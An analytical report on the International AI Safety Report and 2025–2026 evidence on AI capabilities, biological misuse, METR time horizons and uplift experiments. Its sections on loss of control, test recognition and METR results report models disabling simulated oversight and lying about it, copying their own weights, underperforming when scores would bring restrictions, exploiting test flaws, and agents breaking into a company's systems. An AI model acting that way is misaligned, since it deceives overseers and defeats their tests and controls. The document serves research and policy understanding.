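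The second update appeared in November 2025 under the same main title, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). It is not in the table because it covers safeguards and risk management. In a statement published in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said he wanted to give decision-makers timely information before the next full edition and the New Delhi summit.

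The Indian organisers had known since the October update, about four months before the summit, that the Report's chair saw new challenges in biology, cybersecurity and oversight. They could have added a session on any of these without waiting for the full Report.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, and it usually gives better answers when it has more computing power at the time of use. The first full edition was finished in early December 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced test results for o3, its second-generation reasoning model. o3 did so much better than earlier models that Bengio added a note about the results.

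By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report stated with confidence that reasoning models had changed the field. It said that over the previous year, improvements had come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from using more computing power when models run, and less from making models larger. Its best-known example was the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

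This change makes safety testing harder. A reasoning model's ability depends partly on how much computing power it uses, so it can become more capable after its developer has finished testing it. A low test score shows only what the model did with the computing power and tools the testers gave it.

The International AI Safety Report was much less certain about where the improvements would lead. Most of the evidence came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and experts disagreed about whether the gains would extend to other fields. The report presented four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It also cited a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting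 and 8% among forecasters with strong general records.

### Biological weapons

The assessment of biological weapons risk changed more than any other. In May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no strong evidence that existing systems posed this risk. Eight months later, according to the International AI Safety Report, an AI system had sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than experts with internet access. One company had raised its rating of the risk from low to medium.

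During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. The International AI Safety Report treats this as one of the year's main developments.

The companies' decisions show that their tests no longer gave them enough reassurance to release a model with ordinary safeguards. Being unable to rule out dangerous help is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a novice would get such help, and it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

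The direct evidence was weaker. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. One recent trial found that models without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks chosen as stand-ins for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials, which used small samples and older models, had found small effects or none. The International AI Safety Report called the evidence of real-world help "mixed" and asked for larger studies.

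The International AI Safety Report also described two disputes that the new results had not settled. Some experts think that the difficulty of acquiring equipment and regulated materials, and of carrying out the procedures, would still stop most novices. Others disagree about whether AI helps novices more than people with expertise, who could use it to work faster. Countries could therefore draw different lessons from the Report, depending on whether they worry more about amateurs or state laboratories.

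### What the 23% measures

The second edition also reports that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. Most of these tools are specialised programs for work such as designing proteins or predicting the effects of mutations.

The figure comes from work by RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Their researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories and assessed 57 at the frontier of the field in detail (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored each of the 57 on its abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 received a "Red" rating, the highest level of concern, and another 15 received "Amber", which called for case-by-case follow-up.

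The 23% is therefore 13 of 57 tools. The researchers deliberately chose the most advanced tools to assess, so the figure does not apply to biological AI tools in general. They rated each tool's abilities and availability, but did not measure whether anyone could make a weapon with it, which would also require laboratory skills and materials.

The figure is still useful for setting priorities. Eight of the 13 tools with a Red rating were fully open source, so their developers cannot recall them. In a separate survey, researchers found any safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological tools. Zakaria adds that the frontier tools came from 24 countries and that many such tools need only modest computing power, which makes them hard to control through rules for a few large companies. This is one of the strongest arguments for discussing the subject at a large international meeting.

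### Autonomy and loss of control

The International AI Safety Report described rapid progress in AI autonomy from a low base. AI agents (systems that use tools to pursue a goal with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" meant an 80% success rate, which, according to the report, is probably too low for many professional uses without supervision.

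Their judgement on loss of control was more reassuring. Both full editions described existing systems as lacking the necessary abilities. In the second, Bengio and colleagues identified three conditions for such a loss:

1. AI systems have the abilities to undermine human control, such as deceiving people, evading monitoring and carrying out long plans.
2. They have a tendency to use those abilities in harmful ways.
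3. People deploy them where they have enough access and opportunity to cause harm.

The International AI Safety Report described early signs of the first condition, mostly from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and gave false answers about what they had done. In another experiment, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) to a new server. But the models usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect, and they could not combine the necessary skills over long periods in the real world.

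The evidence for the second condition was harder to interpret. Training can give a model goals that its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. But this was a simple game, which is very different from an AI system resisting human control. The International AI Safety Report said there was still not enough evidence to determine whether today's behaviour would develop into such resistance.

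Opinions about the likelihood of loss of control remained divided, and the Report's description of them became slightly milder. The January 2025 edition distinguished three groups: those who considered loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely in the next several years, and those who gave it a modest probability but worried about its severity. The second edition's summary of the debate contrasts people who find the scenarios implausible with people who find them likely enough to deserve attention. It no longer lists those who think loss of control likely as a separate group. This change may only be a simplification, but it doesn't support the idea that the Report became steadily more alarmist.

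The International AI Safety Report softened another judgement, finding that AI systems had generally become more reliable and made up facts less often, although they still made mistakes in complex tasks. A government could fairly cite this as a reason to encourage AI adoption, but not as a reason to stop addressing the risks of weapons or loss of control, since a more reliable model can also be more useful to an attacker.

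### Models that can recognise tests

The report found that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which casts more doubt on the reassuring judgements than any of its other findings. Researchers call this "situational awareness", a model's ability to use information about itself or its circumstances. The term describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness.

Researchers can sometimes see signs in a model's chain of thought, the written steps it produces before an answer, that it has recognized a task as a test. In one experiment on whether o3 would deliberately perform badly, its chain of thought included the possibility that the task was a test of its alignment (whether its goals match its developers' intentions). In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

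The International AI Safety Report was inconsistent about how often models distinguish tests from real use. Its summary described this as having become "more common". Its chapter on loss of control used "regularly" in the text and "sometimes" in a caption. These descriptions could all be true if the ability is growing, but none gives a rate.

This finding weakens some of the Report's other conclusions. If a model performs poorly in a test, it may lack the ability, or it may have recognised the test and behaved differently. The Report acknowledges that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Its statement that existing systems cannot cause a severe loss of control depends partly on such tests, so that statement deserves less confidence than its wording suggests.

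### How much weight the Report can carry

The Report is a good guide to what researchers knew at the time, but it lags behind the newest models. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of it was already old. For example, its chart of performance on tasks relevant to self-replication covers OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old when the edition came out, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was nearly one year old.

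A bigger problem for anyone comparing the Report with what developers say is that some of the evidence is the same. The finding about extra safeguards cites five documents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several are system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a model at release. The only trial that found substantial help with biological weapons tasks also comes from an Anthropic document, and the chart comparing models with experts on biological and chemical tests uses data from the same three companies. When the Report and a system card agree on these points, the agreement is not independent confirmation, because the Report adds expert review and context but relies on the same underlying test.

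Other parts of the evidence are more independent. Outside researchers ran the virology test, RAND and its partner assessed the biological tools, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran the self-replication tests. Both developers and outside evaluators found that models could recognise when they were being tested. The Report's conclusion on that subject is harder to dismiss as marketing by AI companies because it draws on people with different interests.

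Critics have also questioned the report's scope. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms: A System Safety Response to the International AI Safety Report* (2025) criticises the first edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. Reliability is not the same as safety, because a model can work exactly as intended and still be part of an unsafe organisation. The second edition partly addresses this, with sections on institutional problems and on helping society withstand AI-related harm.

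The text of the second edition suggests that Bengio, who campaigns for stronger action on AI, did not make the Report more alarming than the evidence justified. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat". The Report he had chaired seven months earlier was much more restrained and included the views of experts who consider the worst outcomes implausible. New incidents had occurred in between, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that he did not simply write his own position into the Report.

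### What had gone out of date by December 2026

The second edition lists things that, according to most experts, general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematical and scientific problems that require new insight. By December 2026 that item was wrong, because AI systems had proved several famous mathematical conjectures.

Another was to carry out projects lasting several days without help. The International AI Safety Report had also called the reliable automation of long or complex tasks "infeasible" for the time being, and projected that AI would complete programming tasks lasting several days by 2030 if trends continued. By late 2026, AI agents were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress was well ahead of that projection, although completing many such tasks does not show that AI can manage any long project reliably.

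The judgement on loss of control is harder to assess. In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body of 40 experts, released a preliminary report. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour and no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

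The panel went further in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the three conditions from the Report, which in February had still described this behaviour as largely a laboratory finding.

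But the panel did not disprove the Report's central judgement. The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The incident did not meet the Report's stricter definition, because people stopped it. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping one incident does not prove that people could stop the next. Bengio's leading role in both bodies is another reason not to count them as fully separate sources.

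The February assessment held up better on biology. It had found little research on how much easier AI agents make specialised biological tools to use. By July, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited tests in which agents selected and operated several such tools. This supports the concern that users may need less expertise, but the tests did not establish how much the danger had grown. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND study on safeguards, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast, but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

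## Measured capability: reasoning models and autonomous work

The Report's projections about long tasks went out of date within months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 frontier systems, had already described a likely cause of such rapid progress in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models had become better at working through problems step by step, and developers had built better scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide a job into parts. Each improvement probably made the other more useful.

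### How reasoning models work

A language model predicts how a text continues, and its developers first train it on a vast amount of writing. To turn it into a reasoning model, they add a stage of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward:

1. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a program that must pass certain tests.
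2. The model produces several attempts, each with written working and a final answer.
3. The checking program rewards the correct attempts.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that text like that in the rewarded attempts becomes more probable.
5. The process repeats over a very large number of problems.

If the model reaches correct answers more often when it double-checks a result or abandons a bad approach, training makes those habits more common without anyone having to write out the reasoning for it to copy.

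DeepSeek published a detailed account of this method three weeks before the Paris summit. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers applied reinforcement learning to a model they had already built, without changing its size, and tested it on a mathematics competition for American high school students. The share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts, the score reached 86.7%.

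Extra computing while a model is in use helps in two ways. The model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so writing out more steps allows more calculation. It can also use its earlier steps as notes, which turns one hard problem into a series of easier ones.

The other way is to make more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 10% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88%. The real gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and someone still has to identify the correct attempt, which is easy for a program with automatic tests but hard for a policy proposal.

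This extra computing can be expensive. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The Paris organisers could therefore have known that a model's score depended heavily on how much its user spent on computing.

Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear speed-up in several measures of AI progress around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI shared the Report's uncertainty about fields beyond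 programming and mathematics.

### Benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. ARC Prize's benchmarks consist of puzzles that people can solve but that were hard for AI systems when released. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver explores a small interactive game without instructions and has to discover the goal.

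| Benchmark | Near the Paris summit | Near the New Delhi summit | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Did not exist | Under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) by Chollet and colleagues. Google announced the Gemini score four days before the New Delhi summit. The March figure is from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reports that people could solve every game. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quoted ARC Prize's November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

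The two November scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model, but the adapted setup, which suited OpenAI's models, added almost 30 percentage points. An unsuitable scaffold can therefore hide part of what a model can do, just as a limit on computing power can. Scores also jumped from under 1% in eight months, so a government's idea of what AI cannot do may quickly become outdated.

Benchmarks can measure little further progress once models score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Researchers can get around this limit by combining many tests into an index, but the strongest models still perform unevenly across fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch AI's overall index, with 166 points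 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

Few ministers could say what a lead of two points means for public safety. METR developed a measure in more familiar units.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

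1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. **Run the model.** The model gets tools and six separate runs at each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test.
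3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. **Read off the 50% point.** The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where P is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

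A hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a k of 1 has a predicted success rate of 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, on a 60-minute task. The rate is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, on a 15-minute task and 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, on a four-hour task. The model's horizon is therefore one hour at 50% reliability but only 15 minutes at 80%.

Real models show a similar gap between the lengths of tasks they complete 50% and 80% of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that the gap was about two doublings in METR's original data. At the seven-month doubling time of that period, if the best model completed a task half the time, the best model about 14 months later would complete it 80% of the time.

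The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though people often mistake it for how long an AI system can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in much less time. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

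Measuring task length on a logarithmic scale treats the step from ten minutes to twenty as equal to the step from ten hours to twenty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) challenges this assumption, because doubling a task's length need not add the same amount of difficulty each time. The paper's alternative model predicted success better overall than METR's method. This criticism weakens the claim that progress has followed a neat exponential curve, but it does not change the underlying results, in which newer models completed longer tasks.

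### From one hour to a working week

In the twelve months between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubled every seven months, and by a factor of eight if it doubled every four.

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and a possible acceleration from 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

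| Model | Place in the timeline | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released two weeks after the Paris summit | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | In METR's results two months before the New Delhi summit | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Added to METR's results on the last day of the New Delhi summit | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
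| GPT-6 Astra | Measured with new tasks, November 2026 | About a working week | Not comparable with the earlier tasks |

The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is between the growth implied by the two doubling times. The increase is too large to be noise alone, because the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval is well above the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is about twelve times that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its interval is so wide that this multiple is very imprecise.

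The Opus 4.6 result also came too late to influence the New Delhi programme, but its organisers could have used METR's results for Opus 4.5 and the upward trend METR published throughout 2025. The French organisers had no comparable series, so criticising them for ignoring one would be unfair.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. Cotra, who had since joined METR, also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the test had few very long tasks and often relied on guesses of how long people would need.

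METR was running out of hard test tasks. Most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Only five of the 228 tasks in the expanded set take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and since May 2026 METR has marked any result above 16 hours as unreliable. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or longer.

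Cheating also made the model's capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted such runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

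METR then added much longer tasks and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with the new tasks included, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

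The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. It remains untested whether METR's fastest contractors did the hardest tasks. If they did, the growth rate could also be wrong.

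Models' time horizons are much shorter than the headline figures when higher reliability is required. In May 2026 the best public model had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 1.5 hours at 80%, according to Metavert. The 80% figure is more relevant to a business that needs dependable work, though an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once may care more about the 50% figure.

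### The British government's measurements

AISI has tested models on its own tasks since 2023, so its results are a partial check on METR's. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the British government published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, two months before the New Delhi summit. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%.

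The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled about every eight months and described that figure as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter. Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate on simplified tests of self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60%. AISI found no evidence of models attempting self-replication spontaneously.

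AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute had privately revised its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, counting from late 2024 and requiring 80% reliability. The new rate implies growth of about 5.9 times a year, compared with 2.8 times at the old rate. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

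AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) so that its estimates are comparable. Under that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The published figures therefore understate what someone with more computing power could achieve.

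AISI's 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. When the institute applied the same 80% standard to METR's software results, it got 4.2 months. This agreement makes it unlikely that the trend is due only to METR's choice of tasks. But AISI borrowed METR's method, and both use self-contained tasks, so a weakness in that approach would affect both results.

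AISI's more realistic tests are simulated attacks on small company networks. These attacks need sustained planning, which short exercises cannot test. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model began with access to them.

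### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. An employee often has to find out what the customer wants, remember earlier decisions and satisfy people who disagree. METR says its time horizons are closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do than to the abilities of someone who knows the project.

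Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have given more prominence to its own results on messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues had rated their longer tasks for features of real work, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. This is a strong objection to reading a one-hour horizon as the ability to do any hour of a programmer's work, but a weaker one to the trend, because Kwa and colleagues also found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves.

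Newer evidence also raises doubts about the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and author Naam (2026), uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' work. According to Faisal, Naam put the horizon on such work at 80% reliability at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave estimates 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

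Naam compared the companies' data with extrapolations, so his multiples reflect forecast errors as well as the difficulty of real work. But others have found a gap too. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

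METR's November tests included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR called Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

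A model can speed up an employee's work without meeting the employee's standard. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit METR examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

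### The developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes another METR study, the best-known experiment on whether AI saves experienced programmers time. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

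In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterward believed it had saved them 20%. People's impressions, including those of executives and ministers, are therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model with a time horizon of about an hour. The two results are compatible because the horizon tests and the trial measure different things. In the horizon tests, the model works alone on an unfamiliar task and a program checks the result. In the trial, it worked with people who knew their projects thoroughly and had high standards for code they would have to maintain. Explaining the task to the model and correcting its output could take them longer than writing the code themselves.

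METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported on it on 24 February 2026, four days after the New Delhi summit closed. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. The design had also become unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thought the real time savings were probably larger than its estimates.

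The first trial remains good evidence that a high benchmark score does not guarantee higher productivity. This was relevant to the hosts in Paris and New Delhi, who were promoting AI's economic benefits. The result is less reassuring about frontier risk, because an attacker's program does not have to meet the standards of a careful open-source maintainer. The trial also included only 16 developers and tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about models released a year later.

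### Capability and harm

Even a perfect measurement of capability would not give the probability of a disaster, because harm also depends on who has access to a model, whether they want to misuse it, how the model behaves and what protections are in place. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is. AISI warned that its results could not show how well models would attack defended systems in the real world.

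However, rising capability weakens one common reason for reassurance. The Report judged that existing systems could not cause a severe loss of control because they could not carry out long plans, but their ability to do so was improving quickly. Governments at the New Delhi summit therefore had less reason than those at the Paris summit to assume that an AI agent would fail before finishing its task, though they could still argue that models would not try to escape control or that defenders would stop an attack.

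## Controlled experiments on AI help with biological weapons

A model's test scores alone cannot measure biological uplift, so researchers have run uplift experiments, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others without one.

### How an uplift experiment works

The design is similar to a drug trial:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about. Many experiments use novices, and a few use biologists with doctorates.
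2. They assign participants to two groups, usually at random. The control group may use the internet, including search engines, scientific papers and videos. The other group may use the same resources and one or more AI models.
3. Both groups attempt the same task with the same amount of time.
4. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI.
5. The researchers compare the groups. The difference is their estimate of the uplift.

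The control group can use the internet because a real attacker could too. A model provides little uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would find, however alarming its answers look. Researchers often remove the model's safeguards, since otherwise they would partly be measuring how often it refuses to answer.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, a safer task that needs some of the same knowledge or skill. Volunteers might write a plan, answer exam questions or do laboratory work with harmless materials. Written tasks can exaggerate the danger, because a plan that looks good on paper may fail in a laboratory. Proxies can also understate it, because volunteers may be less persistent than a real attacker or worse at getting useful answers from a model.

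Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Completing a whole sequence of tasks is the measure closest to the real danger, but if very few people manage it, the experiment yields little information. Partial scores yield more, but improving a plan from hopeless to poor may not bring anyone closer to a weapon.

### The studies of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND experiment with two chatbots from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three people played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to write an attack plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of the chatbots. Specialists in biology and security rated each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

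The plans averaged 3.30 with a chatbot and 3.52 without one. If the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The team scores give a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the experiment could not exclude a modest benefit. But an extra 0.8 points would have raised the average plan only to about 4.3, and the judges' scale describes a plan rated 4 as having multiple flaws.

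The people on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. One of three additional teams, which was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, wrote the highest-rated plan of any team. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. One of the chatbots refused to answer many detailed questions, so the experiment partly tested its safeguards.

RAND's press release concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might overstate the results, because the experiment covered only planning. The report itself was more careful than the press release. The researchers had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful, and they advised watching future models.

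Less than a week after RAND's study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger experiment with GPT-4. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered five written research questions, each about a different biological agent so that no one would learn a complete process.

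On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction is necessary because checking enough outcomes will eventually turn up a difference by chance. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons. Correcting for all 50 with the usual method would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001.

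This reduces the risk of a false alarm but increases the risk of missing a real danger. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome, and argued that missing a real effect may be far worse than a false alarm in tests of dangerous abilities. "No significant effect" is a fair summary of the formal result, but the evidence suggested a small benefit for experts. The students' smaller gain is harder to interpret because they used the ordinary version of GPT-4, while the experts used one that did not refuse dangerous questions.

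Together, the two studies gave governments reasonable grounds to think that the chatbots of 2023 added little to what a would-be attacker could find online. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous information was already easy to find with a quick search. Since biological terrorism was still rare, they inferred that laboratory access and expertise were probably bigger obstacles than information. This was a good argument for prioritizing control of laboratories and materials over control of chatbots.

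The two studies did not test later models or laboratory work, so they did not support conclusions about either. They also did not cover cyberattacks or loss of control. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, noted when it announced a partnership with OpenAI that the earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers there had been assessing since July 2024 how GPT-4o helps people with standard laboratory tasks. By that month, France had moved misuse down its list of summit priorities.

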